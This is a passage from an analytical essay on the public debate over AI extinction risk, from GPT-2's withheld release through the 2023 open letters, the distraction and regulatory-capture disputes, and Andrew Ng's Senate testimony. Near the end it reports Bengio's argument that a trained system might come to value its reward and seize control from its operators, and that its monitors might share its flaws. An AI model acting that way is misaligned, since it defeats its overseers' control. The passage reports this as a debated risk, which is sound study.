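Howard estimated that reproducing the full model would cost about $100,000. OpenAI had trained its previous model on 8 graphics processors in a month, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed that 80 processors would be enough. Renting them for a month would cost about $50,000, and trial and error might double that.

A government running a disinformation campaign could easily afford this, but many people who might want to study or counter the campaign could not. Withholding the model would therefore do little to stop the most dangerous users and might hamper the defenders more. Howard expected others to catch up in a couple of months, and he still valued that delay because it gave people time to prepare. He said in the end that he did not know whether OpenAI should release the model.

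#### What happened when the models came out

OpenAI released a 355-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in May, a 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. Vanya Cohen, who had built an open version at Brown University, told MIT Technology Review (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, which is close to what Howard had feared.

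Research on the withheld models gave some support to the original worry. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had first picked out the better GPT-2 samples. Another team showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. However, readers found the largest model's output only slightly more credible than that of the previous, 774-million-parameter version, rating them 6.91 and 6.72 out of 10. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, OpenAI cited this small difference as a reason for releasing the model and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

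This doesn't prove that the concern was groundless. In OpenAI's own report on the episode, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) concede that they could not observe what governments or skilled criminals were doing. On public forums, they found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but hardly any with the skill to do it. They believed media attention had prompted these discussions, which had declined by mid-May. If they were right, the publicity around the warning gave some people the idea of misusing the model, although it apparently did no serious harm.

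OpenAI's main defence was that the field needed practice in handling risky research. Jack Clark, its policy director, told MIT Technology Review that anyone who built AGI would need many past examples to draw on, and that somebody had to create the first ones. Hugging Face followed OpenAI in withholding some of its models, and the Allen Institute for AI staged the release of its own text generator. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, applauded the gradual release but wondered "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

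This is better evidence that OpenAI benefited from the attention and handled the press badly than that it made up the concern. The timing of the investment announcement is suspicious, but a company planning to raise money would have wanted publicity for GPT-2 with or without a warning. OpenAI's motives became harder to judge in 2020, when it kept GPT-3, a much larger model, on its own servers and sold access to it. From then on, secrecy could protect the company's revenue as well as the public.

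OpenAI has since changed its account of GPT-2. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company attributed its "outsized caution" over the model to an expectation that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release and had since left OpenAI, denied that this expectation played any part. He thought the new account made caution look alarmist, and so made it easier to keep releasing models until someone had overwhelming evidence of danger. OpenAI and Brundage both treat the original concern as sincere, but neither is disinterested, and OpenAI had more to gain from playing down its early caution in 2025 than in 2019.

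### Criti-hype

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined "criti-hype". UMBAU's *Don't Believe the (Criti)-hype* describes it as critical writing that feeds on hype and even inflates it. If a company boasts that its software can manipulate anyone, a critic who replies that this is terrifying has accepted the boast and repeated it to a new audience. A critic can do this without being dishonest or having anything to gain.

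People often use the idea of criti-hype to make a stronger claim, that companies spread the fear deliberately. One example is the title of a Vice podcast with Vinsel as a guest, *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. Showing this would take evidence of intent, such as internal documents or staff testimony. Showing criti-hype in Vinsel's sense takes less evidence, but more than a frightening headline. The claim about the technology has to be exaggerated, since an accurate warning about a powerful product isn't hype. The warning also has to make people think more highly of the product than they would from using it alone.

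GPT-2 shows how hard this is to establish. The headlines exaggerated, and the episode made OpenAI much better known. But Howard's acquaintances were amazed by the text, so some of the attention would have come without the warning. An experiment could separate the warning's effect from the product's by giving investors the same product announcement with and without a warning and asking how much they would invest. The warning might even put some of them off, since dangerous products attract lawsuits and regulation.

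In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studies how the later excitement over ChatGPT built up, and identifies talk of an apocalypse as one part of it, alongside unease about uncanny chatbots and the spectacle of technology giants competing. This is evidence that fear and promotion appeared together in public discussion of ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many customers or investors the fear attracted. People could also try ChatGPT for themselves.

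### Anthropic and the argument for being at the frontier

In 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least nine other former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). Anthropic (2021) described itself as a safety and research company and planned to spend its first $124 million on large AI systems that people could steer and understand. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the investment. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, also invested.

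Anthropic raised $580 million in a second funding round in 2022. It said the round was led by Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested. Bankman-Fried was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with the money and effort available and has put a lot of both into AI safety. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His crimes have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, but critics of Anthropic have brought up its links to effective altruism ever since.

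New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* suggests that doom talk kept Musk and Bankman-Fried in the news and made them look like visionaries, though it accepts that they might believe it. Tallinn and Moskovitz had a more concrete conflict of interest. Tallinn had helped to found both the Future of Life Institute and CSER, and Moskovitz's fortune paid for Open Philanthropy's grants. Both men supported organisations that warned about AI while owning part of Anthropic, which built it. They could profit if the warnings led to rules that suited Anthropic, but they could lose their investment if the warnings led to a halt, so they did not have a consistent financial reason to raise alarm.

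The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic have defended themselves with much the same argument, that if someone is going to build advanced AI anyway, it is better to have people who worry about the danger at the frontier. They
 say a leading lab can do safety research on the most capable systems, set an example for its competitors and get a hearing from governments. Others imitated the staged release of GPT-2, which is some evidence that a lab can set an example. But the argument also depends on the founders staying careful once they have investors to satisfy, and OpenAI went from being free of "financial obligations" to seeking billions from investors in a little over three years.

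The most damaging objection came from other risk advocates, many of whom had hoped above all to prevent a race. They objected that each new lab puts more pressure on the rest to hurry, and that anyone who thinks the existing labs are careless can use that belief to justify starting another. DeepMind's founders already took the danger seriously when Google bought their company in 2014. Musk has said he helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google with the technology. In 2019 OpenAI said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation to avoid a race, but two years later former staff who shared its concerns were running a competitor, Anthropic, to build AI in their own way. Karnofsky has acknowledged in an interview that some people think OpenAI has made the world worse on balance.

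In the founders' defence, Google, Nvidia and university researchers had their own reasons to build larger models. By August 2019, six months after the GPT-2 announcement, Nvidia's researchers had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's. Progress would probably have continued even if the founders had stayed out of the field. But Nvidia was scaling up a design that OpenAI had just shown to be worth the expense, and Howard had argued that proving something possible is usually the hard part. OpenAI may therefore have brought forward, by an unknown amount, a race that would have happened anyway.

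## March to July 2023: The open letters and the charge of distraction

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a more capable model, GPT-4, in March 2023. About two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on every lab to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI research could continue. The letter said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules that made systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also asked for new regulators, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify AI output.

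The letter did not use the word "extinction", although Fox Business' *Coursera co-founder Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk'* later attributed the phrase "human extinction" to its signatories. The letter came close when it asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", but it also asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and take over fulfilling jobs.

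Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of the smaller AI companies Stability AI and Conjecture. The total later passed 31,000. Yoshua Bengio also signed, as his institute, Mila, announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He and Stuart Russell had both advised on the draft. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no lab agreed to the pause.

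Some of the early signatures on the letter were fake. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, among them. The same article puts the Musk Foundation's 2021 donation to the institute at about €3.5 million, the largest it listed. Musk may have had a commercial motive, because he announced his own AI company, xAI, that July, and a pause would have held back the leading companies as he entered the field. However, the institute's staff wrote the letter, and they said most signatories first saw it when asked to sign.

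### The reply from researchers the letter cited

The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models. A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings together likely words without understanding them. Three days after the letter appeared, the paper's listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, criticized the letter in a statement published by DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, including watermarking, but thought the letter's "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them.

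They named three harms that were already happening: companies exploited workers and took data without permission, synthetic media spread prejudice and made information less reliable, and power was becoming concentrated among a few people. Their claim that the letter addressed none of these is too strong, because the letter mentioned propaganda, asked for watermarks and objected to leaving decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase the critics quoted with approval. But it did not mention the workers who filter a chatbot's output or the artists whose work companies had used.

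They also objected to phrases such as "powerful digital minds". In their view, such language encourages people to trust a chatbot too much and to hold the machine responsible for what its makers do. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to be accountable for their products' output.

Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes Mitchell as saying that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities suited the institute's supporters, and that nobody could tell what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute replied in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that a pause could apply to training runs above some amount of computation, which most researchers consider a good proxy for a model's power. It admitted it might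 be wrong about how soon human-level AI could arrive. It said it also took discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs seriously, had supported the EU's AI Act, and did not see the two sets of problems as mutually exclusive.

### Hinton, Bengio and the one-sentence statement

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He, Bengio and LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Two of the three were now warning about the technology they had helped create. Bengio, who had once been unconcerned, said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed his mind.

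Their support made it harder to dismiss the warnings as ignorance or sales talk, since Hinton had given up his job and Bengio ran an academic institute. But their eminence didn't prove them right, because LeCun had won the same prize and thought they were badly mistaken. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* points out that Hinton's and LeCun's views differ so widely that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong.

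On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, then at Cambridge, had proposed a single sentence because more people could agree on one than on a long letter. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories that day, including Hinton, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Bengio, Dario Amodei and Bill Gates also signed, as did Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, whom headlines had presented as unworried in 2015.

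The statement proposed no policy, so the heads of the leading labs could sign it without changing their plans, which was not true of the pause letter. It is good evidence that many experts took the risk seriously, but poor evidence of what they would give up to reduce it.

Critics made a similar point the next day in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023). They argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. They also asked why, if the signatories did not think this, extinction by AI should rank with an ongoing pandemic and a nuclear threat that Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made imminent.

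Russell's asteroid example answers the question about urgency well, since preparing for later systems may take many years. A lab head could add that stopping alone would only let a less careful rival take the lead, but this is less convincing from people who had just passed up a call for all the labs to stop together.

### *Nature*'s editorial and the burden of proof

By then, the usual reply to the warnings was that they distracted from the problems AI was already causing. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, responded to Hinton and the pause letter by asking people to notice when "sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In June, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

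The passage that AI Now Institute reproduces gives two reasons. The first is the familiar complaint that talk of doomsday fuels a race and attracts investment, plus the claim that it weakens the case for regulating technology firms. The second is that company executives and technologists, a rather uniform group, dominate the discussion and leave other people out. Amba Kak, who directs AI Now, told the journal that industry leaders' letters determine "who counts as an expert in this conversation".

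It's hard to see how the letters weakened the case for regulation, since one called for a moratorium and new regulators, and the other prompted the British prime minister to say that his government was looking at it "very carefully". The second reason is more convincing, because although the statement's signatories included experts on climate, nuclear disarmament and philosophy as well as AI, expertise is different from the experience of a gig worker or migrant whose life an AI system affects.

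In July, the philosopher Huw Price and Matthew Connelly published *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly, 2023), objecting to the editorial. Price had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was defending his own field. He objected again, alone, in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), where he argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He therefore thinks that those who want to set the risk aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather.

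Price takes his standard from commercial aviation. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, roughly one flight in 10 million ends in a serious accident. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Ng later gave the US Senate the same figure, by coincidence, for the chance of his extinction scenario over a century. Price's figure is per flight rather than per century, and he would want a lower limit for extinction than for a plane crash. Still, someone who trusted Ng's inputs could accept Price's principle and not be very worried. The two men disagree mostly about the probability, which Price thinks is far from tiny because leading scientists in the field say so.

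The principle is a good reason to study the risk. It is a much weaker guide to how large a share of public debate the risk should get, which was *Nature*'s complaint. It also leaves out the harm false alarms can do, though Price considers a version of this problem called "Pascal's mugging", in which someone can justify almost any demand by threatening a big enough disaster.

### LeCun, Ng and the Munk Debate

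In June, LeCun called the threat "preposterously ridiculous." *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023) reported his remark alongside a survey of chief executives, many of whom thought AI could destroy humanity in five to ten years. Most chief executives know little about AI research, so the survey measures how far the warnings had spread, not whether they were correct.

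Ng sounded less certain than he had in 2015. After the statement appeared, he wrote on Twitter that he was "struggling to see" how AI could pose a meaningful risk of extinction, although he acknowledged risks from bias, inaccurate output, lost jobs and concentrated power. He promised to look into the matter and asked people to explain it to him. That month he discussed it with Hinton and with Bengio. He and Hinton agreed that AI scientists needed to reach a rough consensus on the risks, as climate scientists had, so that governments could make good policy. His Senate statement that December showed that the talks had not convinced him.

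On 22 June the Munk Debates, a Canadian series, held a public debate on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat" (*Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023). Bengio and Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued for the motion. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against it.

LeCun and Mitchell opposed the motion for different reasons. LeCun accepted that superintelligence was possible, but thought people would control it because nobody would build an unsafe system. Mitchell expected AI to remain inferior to people for a long time and worried that talk of extinction drew attention away from real problems. LeCun's argument relied on AI companies being careful, but Gebru and her colleagues, who also rejected the extinction warnings, thought those companies were already behaving badly.

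Before the debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 92% said they might change their minds. Accounts of the result differ. In one widely repeated count, support fell to 61%, the blog Global Nerdy says the sceptics gained 4%, and Munk Debates (2023) linked to an article reporting that only 3% changed their opinion. The voting system failed at the end of the debate, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and it is unclear how many people replied. A clear majority still agreed with the motion. The sceptics seem to have gained a little, but a change in who answered could produce a difference of this size.

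### The distraction claim as an argument

The distraction claim has three premises:

1. The attention, political time and money available for AI's dangers are limited.
2. Talk of extinction takes up some of them.
3. What it takes would otherwise have gone to harms that AI does now.

If all three are true, present harms get less attention than they otherwise would. Critics usually state the first two and leave out the third, which is the hardest to establish. Warnings of extinction might instead interest people who had never thought about AI, or displace news about unrelated subjects. In either case, present harms could get as much attention as before, or more.

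*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Torben Swoboda and colleagues, sets out a different version of the distraction argument, based on what critics wrote in the press. In this version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, helps companies steer debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The paper examines whether each effect happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

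The answers are mostly unfavourable to the critics. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, have long had great influence over policy, and they usually played risks down. Companies also respond to present harms that threaten their brand. Google, for example, took a Gemini feature offline in 2024 after it generated historically inaccurate pictures of people.

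Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim is largely unsupported but concede that some trade-offs exist. Removing prejudice from a model's training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe, so a regulator with a small staff might have to choose between the two. One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. Readers can check the paper's reasoning, but its authors chose the examples, and most of them favour his employer's side.

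### Testing it on 10,800 people

In April 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published the first systematic test of whether warnings of extinction make people less worried about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments, conducted in 2024 through the survey platform Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out convenient results later.

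One group of participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as an existential threat. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in the writing would not affect the responses. Participants then rated several existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause them, how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

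The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and a less certain 0.12 in the third. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

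One result supports the critics. In the second study, people who had read about extinction expected immediate harms to be less significant, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The larger third study found no such drop, but it wasn't an exact repeat. It included no Britons, and each person rated every statement instead of only one per category. The researchers' conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is about right, though their article's title is more definite.

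Participants in the experiments could also rate both kinds of risk highly without having to choose between them, whereas a committee that spends an afternoon on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software. Reading five headlines once is also very different from following a year of news coverage. By 2024 the control group had probably already heard plenty about extinction, so any distraction caused by earlier warnings would have affected all the groups equally.

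Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), writing from the campaigners' side, argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see nothing in the warnings that concerns them personally. Public concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, extinction may hold less of the public's attention than critics fear, and risk advocates themselves have a practical reason to talk about present harms.

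### Lawmakers' time, research money and news coverage

Public surveys can't measure how lawmakers, funders and editors divide their resources, and there is little other evidence on this. Swoboda and colleagues mention President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. They also cite several laws on deepfakes and similar problems that California's governor signed in 2024, the same year he vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. These examples show that policymakers didn't forget present harms, but not how many hours legislators spent on each subject, since even a bill that is vetoed can take up a great deal of their time.

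The clearest case of extinction taking priority is the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The paper compares this to a climate summit that deals with global warming and not with local air pollution. That comparison won't satisfy people who think bias also deserved a summit, but the government probably wouldn't have held a summit on bias if nobody had mentioned extinction. The pause letter may even have helped with other subjects. According to the Future of Life Institute, which had an interest in saying so, UNESCO used the letter to urge governments to move faster on its principles for AI ethics.

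Funders continued to support organisations working on AI ethics, according to the paper. Critics could reply that this support might have grown faster without the competition, though nobody has a reliable estimate of that. Bristow and colleagues report a related complaint that risk advocates have been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs. Some risk advocates deny any imbalance.

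The main evidence on news coverage is that Google searches for AI ethics and related harms held steady or increased, but searches measure public curiosity, not what editors printed. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist reporting on AI often takes up existential themes, but this doesn't show what that reporting replaced. A proper test would count articles on specific present harms before and after May 2023 and allow for the surge in all AI coverage that followed ChatGPT. Until someone does this, the distraction claim is neither proven nor disproven for any of the three institutions.

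### Similar demands, different remedies

Risk advocates usually reply that people can deal with both problems at once. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, called bias and misinformation urgent when the statement came out, and said societies can manage several risks together. Brauner and Chan (2023) made the same case in their *TIME* article, *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Price adds that early decisions about a technology limit later ones, so regulators should consider both sets of risks from the start.

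The documents of March 2023 give this reply some support. The pause letter and the statement from Gebru and her colleagues both called for watermarks, more openness and accountability for companies that cause harm. Both also rejected leaving decisions to technology executives alone.

Their remedies differed, however. A pause on models larger than GPT-4 would affect a handful of companies, but it would do nothing about a small program that wrongly rejects job applicants, or about how a company obtained the training data for a model it already sells. The letter also called for labs and outside experts to write the safety rules together. Gebru and her colleagues wanted the people affected by the systems to have a say. They also distrusted academics, many of whom they considered financially dependent on Silicon Valley. Gebru and Margaret Mitchell had both left Google after a dispute that began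 with the *Stochastic Parrots* paper, so they had personal reasons to doubt that a company would police itself.

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about whether AI could ever escape human control. People who think it could will see the campaign against bias as trivial next to that danger, while those who think it couldn't will suspect the motives of anyone who keeps bringing it up. The experiments did not resolve this disagreement. Seven months after they appeared, El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, was still challenging each step from self-improving AI to catastrophe. The two groups also have different values. Risk advocates tend to want to protect the largest number of people, including future generations, while their critics give priority to those who are already worst off.

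Some critics also argue that the two concerns overlap. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* suggests that work on present problems, such as the military misuse of AI, would also reduce the long-term danger. An unreliable AI system connected to nuclear weapons could kill millions of people without being superintelligent, and the essay considers such an accident more likely with a flawed system than with a highly capable one. A risk advocate could support strict rules for flawed systems too, but would still want to know who was overseeing the highly capable ones.

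## October to December 2023: The charge that fear serves to shape regulation

By the autumn of 2023, governments were about to act on AI. President Biden signed an executive order on 30 October, a British summit on AI safety opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November, and the European Union was negotiating the final terms of its AI Act. Companies could now gain or lose from how rules were worded. Andrew Ng had asked people in June to explain the danger to him, but by October he was accusing large companies of spreading fear to hold back competitors.

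### What Ng said, and the word "lying"

On 25 October, Ng reported the results of his inquiries in *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, a letter in his newsletter, The Batch. The people he had asked worried that someone might use AI to build a bioweapon, or that an AI system might wipe people out inadvertently, as people have done to other species. He found these arguments "frustratingly vague" and thought they amounted to saying that it could happen. He wrote that he couldn't disprove that, just as he couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to come and destroy us. He also said that some high-school students taking courses from a company his fund had invested in were wary of AI because they had heard it might cause extinction.

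On 30 October the *Australian Financial Review* published an interview in which Ng said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open-source AI, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight after one said* (2023) quotes him as calling this fear a weapon for lobbyists. He objected most to a proposal to license AI, which he called "massively, colossally dumb", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023). He said he favoured thoughtful regulation, but thought no regulation would be better than what governments were then considering.

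Several reports made the accusation sound harsher. According to VentureBeat's *AI pioneers Hinton, Ng, LeCun, Bengio amp up x-risk debate*, Ng had said Big Tech was "lying" about some of the risks. Business Insider's *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023) uses "lying" in its summary and the milder "inflating fears" in its headline. Neither article quotes Ng using the word "lying".

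A company can exploit a fear without lying, because its managers may share it. "Creating fear" comes close to an accusation of lying, but Ng was more careful about individuals. Hogg (2023), in *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears to*, reports that when the conversation turned to Sam Altman, his former student, Ng said he couldn't read Altman's mind and went back to talking about large companies in general. In his letter five days earlier, Ng had written that many of the people who worry are sincere.

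### The quarrel among the researchers

The interview was widely discussed in the industry, but the quarrel had started the day before, on 29 October, when Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute wrote on X that nobody could refute the case for existential risk "with snark and corporate lobbying alone". Yann LeCun, then at Meta, answered that Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were the ones doing "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture of the industry. DailyAI reproduces both posts with their dates. In a passage quoted in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over ‘fearmongering' claim*, LeCun added that if the campaign succeeded, a small number of companies would control AI, which he considered the real catastrophe.

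Unlike Ng, LeCun named people, but he wavered about whether they were dishonest. On 31 October he joked that at least one big company, meaning his own employer, was publishing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". He then said that "lying" was a big word he hadn't used, and that some of the leaders were genuinely worried. He thought they were wrong, exaggerated the danger, and had a superiority complex that led them to trust themselves, but not the public, with AI. If they were sincere, his complaint was about their arrogance and the effect of their lobbying rather than fraud.

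Hassabis denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He said he wanted to discuss three kinds of risk well before a crisis: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the longer-term risk of losing control of very capable systems. His denial is weak evidence, since he would probably have denied the charge even if it were true. Altman said at Cambridge University that he respected Ng but disagreed, according to Capital Brief's *OpenAI's Sam Altman debacle reflects a wider debate over AI safety*. Elon Musk wrote that the risk came from giant computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage". Musk was building a lab that would need such clusters, but his remark still answers part of Ng's complaint, because a government could regulate the clusters without regulating small startups.

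Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, compared fears about AI to earlier moral panics about video games, radio and the bicycle. He also recalled predictions that automation would have eliminated truck drivers by then, though America had a shortage of them. In 2015, Ng had suggested that truck drivers' jobs were a more sensible thing to worry about than killer robots. Meta had released its Llama 2 model for anyone to download that July, so it stood to lose from the licensing that Ng and LeCun opposed.

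### What Hinton's resignation shows

On 31 October, Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that his own departure from Google did not fit the theory of a big-tech conspiracy, because he had left so that he could speak freely about the threat. This overstated Ng's claim, which accused some large companies and not everyone who was worried. But Hinton's example was relevant, because a warning from someone who gives something up to issue it should count for more than one from someone who profits from it.

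How much more depends on what else could have produced each warning. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a listener who can't judge the arguments thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk of extinction is serious. Well-informed people sometimes get such questions wrong, so suppose also that 60% of them would come to believe in the risk if it were serious and 30% would if it were not.

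Now suppose the head of a lab would benefit from stricter rules. He has a 90% chance of issuing a warning if he believes in the danger and a 60% chance if he doesn't. If the risk is serious, he has a 60% chance of believing in it, so the chance of a warning is 60% × 90% + 40% × 60%, or 78%. If the risk isn't serious, he has a 30% chance of believing in it, so the chance of a warning is 30% × 90% + 70% × 60%, or 69%. His warning is therefore only 1.13 times as likely if the risk is serious as if it isn't.

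A scientist would have to resign to speak out. Few people do that, so suppose the chance of doing it is 10% for a scientist who believes in the danger and 0.5% for one who doesn't. The same calculation then gives 6.2% and 3.35%, a ratio of 1.85. The listener updates by multiplying the original odds of 1 to 9 by this ratio.

| Who issues the warning | Chance of the warning if the risk is serious | Chance if it is not | Ratio | Listener's estimate, starting from 10% |
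|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab head who gains by it | 78% | 69% | 1.13 | 11% |
| Scientist who resigns to issue it | 6.2% | 3.35% | 1.85 | 17% |
| Someone known for certain to be sincere | 60% | 30% | 2 | 18% |

On these numbers, the lab head's warning is almost no evidence for the risk, as Ng's argument would suggest. But it is not evidence against the risk either, so a listener who discounts it completely goes back to 10% and has no reason to go lower.

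Hinton's resignation is nearly as good as certainty that he is sincere, but even that certainty would be limited evidence of a serious risk, because sincere experts are so often mistaken. If only 10% of well-informed people would believe in a risk that wasn't serious, certainty about his sincerity would raise the estimated probability that the risk is serious from 10% to 40%. The reliability of expert opinion therefore matters more than anyone's motives, and Hinton's resignation doesn't show how reliable he is.

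His case is also less clear than the one in the table. He was 75 when he left, and Ng attended his retirement party, so he gave up less than a researcher in mid-career would have. Ng had pointed out that people who issue warnings gain attention and speaking fees, which might tempt someone near the end of a career. In a field with thousands of researchers, a few will probably resign over almost any fear, so the news that somebody has resigned is weaker evidence than the resignation of a particular person whose judgement people already respected. Dismissals can be weak evidence too. Clegg would probably have called the fears a moral panic whether or not they were justified, so his doing so is little evidence that they were unjustified.

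### Ng's case to the Senate

Ng went to Washington on 6 December for a forum on "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", the eighth in a series that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, held with three other senators. The written statement Ng submitted, as participants did, is a better test of his position than the interview, because in it he argued about the risk itself as well as about who benefits from fear of it.

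#### The reasons behind one in ten million

Ng gave a reason for each of the three numbers behind his estimate: the chances that a leading AI system goes rogue, that other systems fail to stop it, and that it gains the means to kill everyone.

For the first step he imagined an AI system that is asked to reduce carbon emissions and decides to get rid of humans. He thought this very unlikely because the advanced systems of 2023 already knew that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm. At the same forum, Yoshua Bengio pointed out that a system can know what people want without being disposed to do it. His *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023) explains that developers reward good behaviour and penalise bad behaviour in training, but cannot yet verify which goals the system acquires as a result. It might, for example, come to value the reward itself and take control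 from its operators to secure it.

Ng's reason for the second step was that companies, universities and others were getting better at identifying AI risks. Bengio partly agreed, since he wanted friendly AI systems that could help defend humanity against a rogue one, but he thought nobody yet knew how to build a system reliable enough to do this. If all the leading developers use similar training methods, the systems meant to detect a problem may have the same flaw as the one they are monitoring.

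On the third step, Ng argued that killing every human within a century would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable, and that safeguards around nuclear weapons would make this very hard even for a future AI. On bioweapons, he wrote that most of the biologists he had consulted thought making one would remain difficult even with AI's help. He compared this to winning an Olympic medal, which is still difficult even though ChatGPT can tell someone to find a good coach and train hard. He also proposed a warning sign, which is that well-funded drug companies would be using AI to produce numerous cures quickly and cheaply before terrorists could use it to design dangerous organisms. This is one of the more useful ideas in the statement because people can check it. However, it assumes that making a cure is no harder than making a pathogen, and a cure may be harder because it has to work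 safely in patients.

Ng converted his result, a chance of 1 in 10 million per century, into a rate: this kind of extinction would happen about once in a billion years. The arithmetic is correct if the chance is the same in every century. That assumption might be reasonable for asteroids, but it's a strange one for AI, which had changed drastically in a decade.

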